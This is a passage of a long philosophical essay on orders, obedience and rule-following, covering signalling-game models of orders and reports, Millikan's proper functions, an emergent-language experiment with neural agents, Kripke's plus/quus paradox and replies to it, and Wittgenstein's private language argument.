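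Still, the simpler account could be false. The calls and the stones share 2 bits of information either way, but what A does with the beam would help to decide. If he mortars it into the wall and calls for the next stone, the new translation is a good one. If he throws it down and shouts "Slab!" again while B grins, B is systematically disobeying, which requires him to understand the calls.

An assistant who always brings one of the three stones not called for, chosen evenly, is in between. The mutual information between the calls and the stones he brings is about 0.42 bits, roughly the same as if he obeyed 61 per cent of the time. The explorer could translate "Slab!" as "Anything but a slab!" and report perfect obedience.

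Perfect compliance and 2 bits of information don't show that an assistant is obeying either. A deaf assistant who watched the wall and brought whichever stone the wall needed next would have the same record until A called for a different one.

### Orders and reports in the models

It is also unclear whether the messages in Lewis's game are orders. In a signalling system, each message corresponds to both a state of the wall and an action, so it could equally well mean "The wall needs a slab" or "Bring a slab". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes such meanings as hybrids of assertion and directive.

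Lewis had noticed the problem and proposed a test. A message is a "signal-that", or report, if only the receiver has to deliberate about what to do, and a "signal-to", or order, if only the sender does. If either description fits, it is neutral. In his example of Paul Revere and the belfry lanterns, a receiver told to do whatever seems best, assuming that the redcoats are coming by land, is receiving a report. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) objects that this definition gives every message in a system the same status. It suggests comparing how much discretion the sender and receiver each have, which makes status a matter of degree.

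Huttegger found the distinction between reports and orders useful for animal signals. When vervet monkeys hear the snake alarm, they stand up and look around. They still have to decide what to do, so the call looks like a report. When they hear the leopard alarm, they usually run straight up a tree, which looks more like a response to an order. In the Taï forest, a chimpanzee called Brutus directed his group by drumming on trees. If he drummed on two trees in succession, the group changed course to follow the direction from the first tree to the second. If he drummed twice on the same tree, they rested for about an hour.

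In Huttegger's formal model, deliberation is part of each player's strategy. In one state of the world, action is urgent, so the sender should work out what to do and the receiver should act at once. In the other, there is time for the sender to pass on the news and the receiver to decide. The players score only if the receiver does the right thing and the right player has deliberated. In simulations, the population always reached one of the two arrangements that achieve this, in which one message is an order and the other a report. When Huttegger gave players half the score if the wrong one deliberated, the population still reached a full solution in about 80 per cent of runs. In the rest, one side did all the deliberating.

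Chen reports two objections to this model. Franke pointed out that field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking who has deliberated. Kevin Zollman argued that a message in Huttegger's solutions carries perfect information about both the state and the action, whereas an order should reveal only the action and a report only the state.

Zollman's own model has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. Suppose two men have a ladder, and one should climb while the other holds it. On some days the man on the left should climb, and on other days the man on the right. The foreman can shout "Left!" to both. That is a report, because the same word leads one man to climb and the other to hold the ladder. Or he can say "Climb!" to one and "Hold!" to the other. These are orders, because each word goes with one action but doesn't by itself show which kind of day it is. A man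 who knows which side he is on could work that out, so the contrast depends on considering the word apart from its hearer.

In both models every message is a single unit, so neither captures the grammatical difference between "The door is closed" and "Close the door". Chen gives messages two parts. In some states the sender's report is enough to determine the right action, while in others the receiver must also consult something that only he can see. Simulated players could learn to use one part of the message to tell these situations apart, and did so in about a third of the optimal codes they reached. Chen treats that part as marking the message as imperative or indicative, but concedes that it could be read as reporting another fact about the world, which would make every message a report.

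None of these tests picks out orders in the full sense. Huttegger gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient what to do because the patient can't judge for himself. By Lewis's test this is an imperative, but Hobbes would have called it counsel. A soldier may deliberate for an hour before carrying out an order, and it is still an order during that time. The models capture something closer to instruction, which doesn't need authority.

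### Often enough

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) asks why people keep using imperatives. She answers that speakers repeat a form of words because it has the effect they want "in some critical proportion of cases", and that hearers keep responding in the usual way because they benefit from it often enough. For an imperative, the effect speakers want is that the hearer does what it says. Millikan uses the term "proper function" for an effect that explains why something survives in this way.

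A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although almost none do. Imperatives could likewise stay in use even if hearers ignored most of them.

Her account therefore allows more disobedience than Lewis's. In *Convention*, a regularity counts as a convention only if people generally conform to it, partly because they expect others to. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* says that this dependence on compliance was the main reason Lewis's theory disappointed legal philosophers, since people don't obey a legal rule merely because others obey it. For Millikan, a convention can exist without even general adherence, as long as it can perform its function.

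Her phrase "critical proportion" doesn't come with a number, but for the builder it is easy to see what the number would depend on. Let p be the chance that A gets the stone he wants if he calls for it, and p₀ the chance that he gets it without calling. If he calls, he can expect p × benefit − cost, where the cost is the effort of calling. If he keeps quiet, he can expect p₀ × benefit. Calling therefore pays only if

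(p − p₀) × benefit > cost.

Suppose that B picks stones at random when A doesn't call, so p₀ is 0.25. The right stone adds 10 to A's payoff, and each call subtracts 2. Calling then benefits A only if p − 0.25 exceeds 0.2, which means p must exceed 0.45. If B brings the right stone 46 per cent of the time, A is better off calling, even though more than half of his calls fail. If B's errors are evenly spread, a compliance rate of 45 per cent corresponds to only about 0.14 bits of shared information.

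The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances. If a call costs only 0.5, compliance of just over 30 per cent is enough. A sailor who has fallen overboard will certainly drown if he doesn't shout. If rescue is worth 1,000 and a shout costs 2, shouting is worthwhile if it works more than once in 500 times. But if B watches the wall and brings the right stone 80 per cent of the time without any call, p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so A should not call even though B does most of what A would have ordered. How much the calls change B's behaviour matters more than the rate of compliance.

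This gives some support to the pointlessness reading of Wittgenstein's §345. If nobody ever obeyed, p would be no higher than p₀, and any call that took effort would be wasted. The formula doesn't support the impossibility reading. If a builder's assistant gets worse and p falls from 0.46 to 0.44, the builder has a reason to stop calling for slabs, but his last call means the same as the earlier ones. The threshold also assumes that the benefit comes from getting the stone, so it doesn't apply to the manager who gives orders during a strike to justify dismissals.

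Millikan's account has trouble with people who understand an order and refuse it. Followers of Grice separate understanding an utterance from believing it or complying with it. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology* argues that Millikan can keep this separation only in a restricted sense, because she denies that understanding what someone says requires working out what the speaker has in mind. The crane driver on strike, who knows exactly which girder the foreman means, is therefore an awkward case for her. Millikan could reply that his understanding of "Lift it!" depends on a long history of drivers lifting things when told to. This is plausible, but it explains how he came to understand the order without explaining what his understanding consists in.

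### What the models assume

Lewis's basic game assumes that sender and receiver want the same thing, because both score when the right stone arrives. This fits a rescue party better than a prison, since people often give orders precisely because the hearer would prefer to do something else. A modeller could add a penalty for disobedience to bring the game closer to John Austin's theory. But unless the sender imposes the penalty himself, like the chief of the disobedient tribe, the model assumes that someone else will obey him by imposing it, which is some of the obedience it was meant to explain.

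The standard games also don't represent uptake, the receiver's understanding of a message, separately from his action. If he understands a message but defies it, his defiance appears as a failure to coordinate, and if he defies it regularly, he can appear to be using a different code. The model can't represent the grinning assistant as knowing what "Slab!" means, because it contains no other uses of the word that could reveal his knowledge. The games show how a system of calls could start among creatures without a language, but they don't show what would happen to English if workers stopped obeying.

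The formula treats p as fixed, although B may stop listening to a builder who calls for useless stones all day. It also leaves out what B gets. If B gains nothing from fetching slabs and hurts his back doing it, p won't stay above 0.45 for long, however much A values them. This is why Millikan requires hearers to benefit as well.

Finally, a payoff isn't the same as a standard of correctness. Two players in a signalling system succeed together, and the modeller can say that a receiver who fetches the wrong stone has made a mistake, but it is harder to say whether it is a mistake for the receiver. An urn with more balls of one colour makes some actions more likely, but it would be strange to say the urn was wrong when the rarer colour came up.

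### Signals that trained agents developed

Some recent experiments replace the urns with neural networks. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks that started without any language. Each agent has one of three private states, which it observes only at the start of a ten-step episode. At every step, it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can learn its partner's state only through a channel that carries one of six tokens, or silence, at each step. The reward depends on both actions being right and does not specify which token should stand for which state.

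The agents developed working codes in all ten training runs. They chose the right action for their partner's state 91 per cent of the time with messages and 33 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, without them. No two runs produced the same code. When Wu and Xiao paired senders with receivers from other runs, messages no longer helped on average, and they made performance worse in 51 of 90 pairings. An assistant trained on one building site would have the same problem on another where "Slab!" meant "Bring a beam!".

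These signals are reports rather than commands. The right action depends on the partner's state, a number that only the receiver sees, and the time step, so the same token can require different actions. The sender passes on its state and the receiver works out what to do, which makes the token a signal-that by Lewis's test. The study shows that trained networks can build a regular connection between signs and conduct from nothing, as Skyrms's populations do, but it doesn't show one network obeying another.

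In an appendix on Wittgenstein, Wu and Xiao consider whether the agents follow rules. The agents' behaviour is consistent with a rule such as "use this token for that state", although nobody stated it and the agents didn't represent it as a rule. Wu and Xiao write that whether the agents follow the rule or merely accord with it "depends on one's philosophical ...", and that the structural facts are the same either way. They also argue that the task reward supplies a practice in which correct and incorrect uses can be told apart.

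The structural facts may matter more than this suggests, because another experiment in the study bears on whether the agents have a standard of correctness. The researchers sent each agent a copy of its own last token, and in a quarter of cases replaced the copy with a random token. Sending a token carried a small penalty, so agents had a reason to stay silent once their partner had the message. Forcing a mismatch at an early step made the agent about 23 percentage points more likely to send another token at the next step, and the extra token made the partner more accurate. In a control condition, the copy came from a different episode and so gave no information about the current message. Agents trained in that condition showed no such response.

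An agent that speaks again when the returned token differs from the one it selected is responding to a mismatch, which the urns can't do. But it is checking only whether the selected token arrived, not whether that token was right for the state. If it chose the wrong token and got it back unchanged, it would have no mismatch to respond to.

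## The rule-following problem and the main replies to it

A standard of correctness has to cover cases that nobody has met yet. Wittgenstein shows how puzzling this is with a pupil who has learnt to write number series on command (§185). At the order "+1" he writes the natural numbers, and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He has passed his teacher's exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

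The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he doesn't see anything wrong. When the teacher says he should have added two, he says he thought this was what he was supposed to do, or he points to the earlier numbers and says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is useless because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes the order "+2" as other people would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

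The pupil is neither careless nor rebellious. He recognises that the teacher has given him an order, and he wants to carry it out.

In §186, Wittgenstein considers the reply that 1002 is right because it is what the teacher meant. He asks whether the teacher also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. The teacher can't have thought of every such step. If the teacher says he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, he has only produced another sentence, and we can still ask what follows from that sentence at 1000. Wittgenstein lets the teacher say that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 comes after 1000 (§187). Wittgenstein takes this to mean roughly that the teacher would have said "1002" if asked, and compares it to "If he had fallen into the water, I should have jumped in after him." But he rejects the idea that the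 teacher's mind flew ahead and took all the steps before the pupil reached them (§188).

### Interpretations and signposts

In §201 Wittgenstein states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be interpreted as according with the rule. Writing 1004 after 1000 accords with "+2" if "+2" means "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". But any action can also be interpreted as conflicting with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

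Wittgenstein then says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. People who fall into it give one interpretation after another, each satisfying them only until they think of the next. He concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", seen in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases. He would restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another.

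Wittgenstein's example in §198 is a signpost. A walker who doubted which way it pointed could look for a card explaining that one goes in the direction of the narrow end, but he could also doubt how to read the card. Walkers usually just react to signposts as they have learnt to, without consulting a card. Wittgenstein realises that this only explains how people came to go by signposts, and adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Whether a custom needs more than one person is a separate dispute, centred on §202.

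If someone asks the teacher why he writes 1002, he can give reasons, but they will soon run out. At that point Wittgenstein has reached bedrock and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do" (§217). In §219 he writes that he obeys a rule "blindly", by which he means that he doesn't choose between interpretations, not that he guesses. If someone he fears orders him to continue a series, he does so quickly and with perfect certainty, and the lack of reasons doesn't trouble him (§212).

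This explains how someone can follow a rule without an infinite series of interpretations. It may not explain why 1002 is right, since the pupil could also say that 1004 is simply what he does.

### 68 + 57

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him and doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of all his formulations.

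Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer "125". A sceptic then suggests that the answer should have been "5", because by "plus" you have always meant a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have done so far has the same answer under both functions. If you meant quus by "plus" and want to keep using the word as you always have, you should say "5".

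The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts, and it is the answer that fits what you meant by "plus", which he questions. He grants you a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your past behaviour and states of mind. If you still can't find anything that made "plus" mean addition, he concludes that nothing did.

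Kripke asks about past meaning because a skeptic who began by doubting what words mean now couldn't state the doubt. But if nothing made you mean addition yesterday, nothing makes you mean it today. Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but says that if it is false, some fact must make it false. That fact must make it true that you meant plus and not quus. It must also show why you are justified in answering "125", so that your answer is not what Kripke calls "an unjustified leap in the dark".

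The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which covers chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and tables everywhere else. Someone who has never been to Paris has applied "table" only to tabairs.

### Searching the speaker's past

A speaker's past answers can't be the fact that Kripke's sceptic wants, because they fit both plus and quus. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that they wouldn't settle what he meant even if he had once worked out 68 + 57 and said "125". The right answer is the one that fits what he intended by "plus", and his past answers don't establish what he intended, since the earlier "125" would have been a mistake if he meant quus.

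He may reply that he learnt a general instruction, not just a set of examples. To add two numbers, he counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what he meant by "count". Perhaps it meant counting in the ordinary way unless the heap came from combining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. A mathematician might offer axioms for addition instead, but they also consist of words and symbols. Kripke also observes that many people use the plus sign well without knowing any axioms.

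Kripke rejects the idea that meaning addition is an inner experience with its own feel, like a headache. He argues that nobody could work out from such a feeling what to do with a new sum, and that introspection doesn't find the feeling anyway. A mental image would be no more help with the new sum. Wittgenstein had already looked for an experience of being guided (§§172–178). He compares someone led blindfold by the hand, someone following a dance partner and someone walking along a field track, and asks what their experiences have in common. Then he suggests drawing a doodle and copying it. While copying, he notices nothing special, but afterwards he feels that there must have been something more. He also imagines a servant who drops the tea tray with every outward sign of carefulness. This suggests that an experience that often accompanies careful work doesn't make the work careful.

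Addition is a simpler function than quus, but this doesn't answer the sceptic. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses, and the sceptic claims that there is no fact for these hypotheses to be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) adds that speakers don't look for the simplest explanation of their past behaviour to discover what they mean.

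The philosopher David Lewis made simplicity part of what meaning is. He held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really are alike. Quadding is less natural than adding because its definition needs an extra "or", so it is less eligible as something to intend. The more natural candidate that fits the facts about a speaker is automatically the one he means, so he doesn't have to infer anything. This answers the complaint that simplicity only chooses between hypotheses, but makes it harder to explain why people generally know what they mean without consulting a theory of natural properties. Paul Boghossian has also objected that a notion of naturalness suited to laws of nature has no obvious application to mathematical functions.

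### Reversing a list

In *Filter Equivariant Functions*, Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) find something close to what Boghossian thinks is missing, for one small class of functions. They begin with quus and ask how a few examples could settle what an operation should do to longer lists. We expect an operation that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2] to turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], but it might reverse lists of two and leave longer ones unchanged.

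They rule this out with two symmetries. An operation has the first if replacing the items in a list by other items, one by one, gives the same result before the operation as after it. Such an operation can't depend on which items the list contains, so one that swaps 2 and 3 will swap any pair. The second symmetry concerns filters, which keep only the items that meet some condition:

operation(filter(list)) = filter(operation(list)), for every filter.

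For the list [2, 4, 3], removing the 4 leaves [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2], so 3 must come before 2 in the full answer. Removing the 3 leaves [2, 4], which becomes [4, 2], so 4 must come before 2. Removing the 2 leaves [4, 3], which becomes [3, 4], so 3 must come before 4. The only answer that fits is [3, 4, 2]. In this way, one example of length two determines what the operation does to every longer list.

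A pupil who left [2, 4, 3] alone would break the second symmetry, because removing the 4 from his answer gives [2, 3] and not [3, 2]. So in a precise sense he has stopped doing the same thing. But some ordinary rules break it too. Writing the first item once, the second twice and the third three times turns [3, 7, 5] into [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Removing the 3 first gives [7, 5, 5], but removing it afterwards gives [7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. A child could learn this rule, and we would not call her continuation bent.

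The symmetries therefore help only someone who already knows that the rule has them. Lewis and colleagues don't claim to have answered Kripke, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could question the symmetries too.

### What the speaker would have said

Although you had never worked out 68 + 57, you would have said "125" if someone had asked. This fact about your past favours addition over quus, and dispositionalists hold that meaning consists of such facts. On the simplest version of this view, a person means addition by "plus" if she would answer any addition problem with the sum.

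This can't be true of any actual person, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions will then fit both functions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that could never happen. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's answer, that one can imagine the glass there without changing it. To imagine a person adding the enormous numbers, one might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean that she has the ability to do so now.

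Mistakes are a worse problem for the view that dispositions fix meaning. Smith forgets to carry, so he answers "28" to 19 + 19, and he would make the same slip tomorrow. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix his meaning, he means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer. The same problem arises for calculating machines. Wittgenstein remarks in §193 that people often speak as if a machine's future movements were already in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. If a cog melts and a calculator prints 5, its physical dispositions include printing 5. We can call this a malfunction only if we know what somebody built or used the calculator to do.

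Jared Warren has tried to separate mistakes from meaning without mentioning meaning. In his account, meaning depends on the answers a speaker is stably disposed to give in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. She should then answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and rechecking should lead her back to it. But a clear-headed woman who means one of the bent functions and answers with the sum is making a mistake in a normal situation. To exclude her, Warren would have to say that normal speakers mean addition, which is what he set out to explain. *Rule‐Following II* (Reiland, 2024) describes a related objection by Guardo, who calls it the privilege problem. It isn't obvious why the dispositions people show when clear-headed should fix meaning, rather than the wider set that includes their slips.

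Even a disposition that matched addition everywhere might not be enough for Kripke. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," he writes. If you mean addition, it follows that you should say "125", not that you will. Some philosophers reply that an answer can be correct without anyone being obliged to give it, which narrows the gap between meaning and disposition. But there is a further objection, which is that a speaker doesn't say "125" on the grounds that she is disposed to say it. Reiland thinks this objection succeeds against dispositional accounts of how speakers use words, because people use words intentionally, but fails against dispositional accounts of basic mental representation, because nobody forms those representations on purpose.

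### Hoverflies

Millikan's theory of proper functions offers a way to tell mistakes from meaning without relying on what anyone is disposed to do. A thing can have a function it rarely performs, so a creature can have the biological purpose of conforming to a rule it often breaks.

One of her examples is the male hoverfly, who intercepts a female by turning at an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across his eye. An injured male may be disposed to turn the wrong way every time, but those turns are still mistakes, because his ancestors left descendants by turning the right way.

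A sceptic can propose a bent hoverfly rule that matches every turn the fly's ancestors made but requires something absurd at one angle that never came up. Millikan replies that the absurd clause doesn't help explain why those ancestors succeeded. This is true, but their success didn't depend on following the straight rule at that angle either. Hoverfly history is finite, like the speaker's record of sums, and both rules fit it. The straight rule gives the better explanation, but judging it better seems to rely on simplicity or naturalness again.

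Millikan's defenders can reply that biologists choose between explanations in this way all the time, and nobody concludes that hearts have no function. That is a fair reply, and it leaves meaning in no worse a position than biology. But it works better for flies than for arithmetic. No one's ancestors survived because they could add sixty-digit numbers, so Millikan has to explain how a general capacity to learn, which did help them survive, can give a particular pupil the purpose of adding 2. Kripke's second demand was also for a justification, and the hoverfly conforms to its rule without having any reason to.

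### Stopping at meaning

Perhaps the search fails because the sceptic won't accept the obvious answer, that you meant addition. Meaning something may be a basic fact, which doesn't have to consist in anything else. Kripke considered this reply desperate. He thought that it left the basic state mysterious, and that it was hard to see how a state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

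The philosopher John McDowell replies that Kripke has again assumed that whatever is in the mind needs interpreting. Wittgenstein answered the paradox by rejecting that assumption. If a pupil's understanding of "+2" isn't another sign, it doesn't need a further sign to explain it. As for the finite mind, Lawson (2025) points out in *Kripkenstein's Monster* that a person who grasps a rule needn't have all its applications in mind. It would be enough if she could carry out a process that produces the right answer in each new case. This removes the threat of contradiction, but the sceptic will still ask which process she is carrying out.

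Those who take meaning or content to be basic disagree about what is basic. Boghossian has favoured treating the contents of thoughts as basic, but found this implausible for the meanings of words. Crispin Wright proposes that what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about what she intends, and suggests that meaning works in a similar way. This explains why speakers can usually say what they mean without investigating themselves, which was difficult to explain on Lewis's account. But a judgement also has a content, and Wright takes the notion of judgement as given.

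The view is weakest at explaining how the pupil came to mean something by "plus", when earlier in his childhood he meant nothing by it. Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, argues that people who refuse to reduce meaning to anything else can't explain this change without risking the reduction they reject. If they describe the pupil's progress only in terms of sounds, rewards and habits, they have apparently explained meaning in simpler terms, but if they describe him as understanding more each week, they have assumed that he already understands something.

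### Going on correctly

Hannah Ginsborg has proposed a position between dispositionalism and the view that meaning is basic. In *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), she starts from the pupil of §185. A child who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 and writes 10 may regard 10 as the appropriate number to write next before she has any idea of a rule. Ginsborg uses this attitude to answer Kripke in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011). On her account, you meant addition by "plus" if you were disposed to answer "68 plus 57" with "125" and to regard that answer as appropriate given how you had used the word before. The disposition to give that answer fixes which function you meant, and the sense of appropriateness distinguishes you from a parrot or a calculator.

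She calls this sense of appropriateness primitive because it doesn't depend on knowing a rule or having a reason. It therefore avoids the regress of interpretations. It also fits Wittgenstein's remark about bedrock and seems to match how people continue a simple series.

However, the pupil who writes 1004 also takes his answer to be appropriate to what came before, and he says so. Ginsborg can answer that he is therefore following a different rule. But if his dispositions determine which rule he is following, her account also faces the problems that finite lives and systematic mistakes pose for dispositional accounts. For example, someone who forgets to carry when adding usually feels that the wrong answer, "28", is appropriate.

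A sceptic can also ask what makes it true that you take "125" to be correct rather than "quorrect", meaning correct until some date and not afterwards. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness can't be reinterpreted in this way. Reiland says she needs to do more to make this plausible, and suggests she might appeal to an innate concept with an evolutionary history. He also thinks her account fits continuing a series better than it fits talking. A liar who sees a table and says "artwork" uses the word with its usual meaning, though he isn't exercising his disposition to say "artwork" when he sees an artwork.

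Alexander Miller, in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, sees no reason to prefer Ginsborg's account to the views of McDowell and Barry Stroud, who don't try to explain meaning in simpler terms. But Ginsborg, unlike them, describes what a child has before having rules. Whether this answers Thornton depends on whether a child could have a sense of correctness without already having concepts.

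Lawson proposes an explanation for why the replies fail in different places. When people think about their own case, they are confident that meaning guides them, as Kripke is when he writes that something in his mind instructs him. They are also confident that speakers make mistakes, because they see others do so, for example by forgetting to carry when adding. A theory built from one of these points of view tends to look wrong from the other. Dispositions can be observed in other people but don't guide anyone, and a speaker can feel Ginsborg's sense of appropriateness even while making a mistake.

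### Did Kripke misread the text?

G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker attacked Kripke's book in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They argued that Kripke had read Wittgenstein as accepting a paradox that Wittgenstein goes on to reject in §201 as a misunderstanding. McDowell made the same complaint. They are surely right on this point, since Wittgenstein says so explicitly just after the lines that Kripke makes central.

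Baker and Hacker also thought that the sceptic's question was confused. The sceptic treats the rule "+2" and the act of writing 1002 after 1000 as two separate things, and asks what connects them. In their view, nothing connects them because no connection is needed. Someone who doesn't know that 1002 comes next doesn't know what the rule is. Wittgenstein says something similar about orders in §458, where an order to do something needs nothing further to connect it to the action that would carry it out.

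Baker and Hacker's argument explains why "+2" requires 1002 after 1000. It doesn't explain why the pupil should count as having grasped "+2" and not the rule that changes at 1000, which is just as closely connected with 1004. Kripke's sceptic can accept everything Baker and Hacker say about rules and still ask which one a particular person is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point against Stroud, that one can ask what makes standards of correctness possible without assuming that understanding is always interpretation. The charge that Kripke misread Wittgenstein therefore counts against him as a commentator but doesn't solve his problem. Kripke also gave a sceptical solution, in terms of agreement with a community, which Baker and Hacker rejected too.

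### The e-mail rule

Boghossian thinks that even if someone solved Kripke's problem by showing that there are facts about which rules people accept, it would still be puzzling how anyone acts on a rule. He finds this puzzle in Wittgenstein, who asks of steps already traced through the whole of space, "how would it help?" (§219).

Reiland sets out Boghossian's example. You have resolved to answer every e-mail as soon as you receive it. A message arrives, and you reason as follows:

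1. If I have just received an e-mail, I must answer it immediately.
2. I have just received this e-mail.
3. So I must answer it immediately.

Getting from the first two lines to the third requires an inference. Boghossian holds that inferring is itself following a rule, in this case the rule that from "If C, do A" and "C" you must conclude "Do A". To apply that rule to your e-mail, you would have to notice that your first two lines have the right form and infer that you should draw the conclusion. That inference would require applying a rule too, and so on without end, so you would never answer the e-mail.

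If following a rule always requires inference, and inference always requires following a rule, nobody can do either. Boghossian considers whether accepting a rule might be something less than having an intention, such as having a disposition, but finds that a disposition doesn't make the action reasonable from the person's own point of view. He sees no solution except to deny that following a rule requires inference and to treat rule-following as basic. Wright concludes that in the simplest uses of language, people aren't really guided by anything.

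Miller also denies that applying a rule requires a further inference, but he explains the application by training and custom. A person with the right training moves from the rule and the new e-mail to the reply without consulting anything else, like the walker at the signpost. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory, because the first two lines seem to support the third and not merely to cause it. He would instead question the claim that inferring means following a rule. It does seem too intellectual to suppose that everyone who draws a conclusion consults a rule of logic. If people can see, without applying a rule, that two thoughts support a third, the regress stops after one step. This looks like the simpler solution, although philosophers would still have to say what inferring is.

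### Orders for cases nobody considered

The e-mail rule would work the same way as an employer's order. Like the teacher, the employer has in mind at most a few of the cases in which his employees will have to obey it. But an order to answer every e-mail immediately also covers a message that arrives next March from someone he has never heard of.

Some new cases are unclear in an everyday way. A sentry ordered to let nobody through without a pass may not know what to do about an ambulance, and his officer may not have meant anything in particular about ambulances. Kripke's problem also affects cases that nobody would find doubtful. Suppose Wittgenstein's builder has called "Slab!" a thousand times, and his assistant has brought one slab each time. At the next call the assistant brings two, and when the builder complains, he says he did the same as before. The builder never thought about the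 thousand-and-first call, just as the teacher never thought about 1002, but we would say without hesitation that the builder had ordered one slab.

Unlike Kripke's speaker, the builder can issue a ruling. He has authority over the assistant, so if he says "From now on, two", two is right. Wittgenstein suggests in §186 that it would be almost more correct to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. But a decision to have two slabs would be a new order. The builder's authority can't make it true that he was ordering two slabs all along, and whether the assistant obeyed at the thousand-and-first call depends on the old order.

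Obedience therefore depends on the rule-following problem in a way that mere compliance with a finished series of calls does not. If nothing fixes what "Slab!" required at that call, there is no fact about whether the assistant obeyed it. Even if his understanding does fix what he was trying to do, his first thousand deliveries don't show whether he understood the order as the builder did. The same limit applies to testing a language model on sums longer than those in its training. Correct answers rule out only the bent rules that would have given different answers to the sums tested.

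## Private language and whether a rule needs a community

The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 believes that he is obeying the order "+2". In §202 Wittgenstein says that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, and infers that nobody can obey a rule "privately".

It's unclear what this forbids. A clerk who adds up a column of figures in a locked office is doing it privately in the everyday sense, but someone else could check the sum. Wittgenstein may mean only that nobody can follow a rule if no one else could ever check whether they had followed it. Or he may mean that a person who had never belonged to a community couldn't follow rules at all. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s.

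### A diary with one sign

In §243 Wittgenstein asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A secret code wouldn't qualify because other people can learn to read it, as they did with the code Samuel Pepys used in parts of his diary (Law, 2025, *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument*). Ordinary words for sensations don't qualify either. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use instead of crying (§244), and they can tell whether he has learnt to use "pain" properly.

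§258 describes a man who writes "S" in a calendar on every day he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. This is supposed to make him remember the connection between them correctly in future. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no criterion of correctness. "Whatever is going to seem right to me is right," he writes, and that means we can't talk about "right" here. §202 requires that someone can think he is following a rule and be mistaken, but the diarist can't make that mistake.

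### A bad memory or nothing to remember

Many readers have thought that the diarist's problem is his memory. On Tuesday he has a sensation that seems to be the one he named on Monday, but he can't get Monday's sensation back to compare them. Law contrasts him with someone who names the colour of a piece of card "puce", keeps the card in a drawer and checks it when in doubt. If nobody could ever correct the diarist's mistakes, the argument goes, it makes no sense to call his entries correct.

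If unreliable memory ruled out a private language, it would also rule out a public one, because speakers of a public language rely on memory too. The owner of the card has to remember that it is the right card and that "puce" was the word he chose. If he asks a friend, he has to remember what her words mean.

Hans-Johann Glock gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention memory: nothing counts as a standard if nobody could use it, even in principle, to tell correct applications from incorrect ones. Law replies with a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks he can't remember whether the sign marks the days with a rat or the days without. He has no key and nobody to ask, yet he has been following a rule all along. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, also thinks that contingently private languages,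 which only one person happens to understand, count against the argument of §258. But a guard watching the cell could have checked the marks against the days when a rat appeared. The example therefore shows that someone can follow a rule without being able to check his own work, but it doesn't show that there could be a rule nobody could check.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* defends a different reading, on which even an excellent memory wouldn't help the diarist. If by "S" on Tuesday he means the sort of sensation he is having now, "This is S" can't be false, so it is at best another attempt to define the sign, not a judgement about the sensation. If he instead means the sensation he named on Monday, that assumes he succeeded in naming one, which is the point in dispute.

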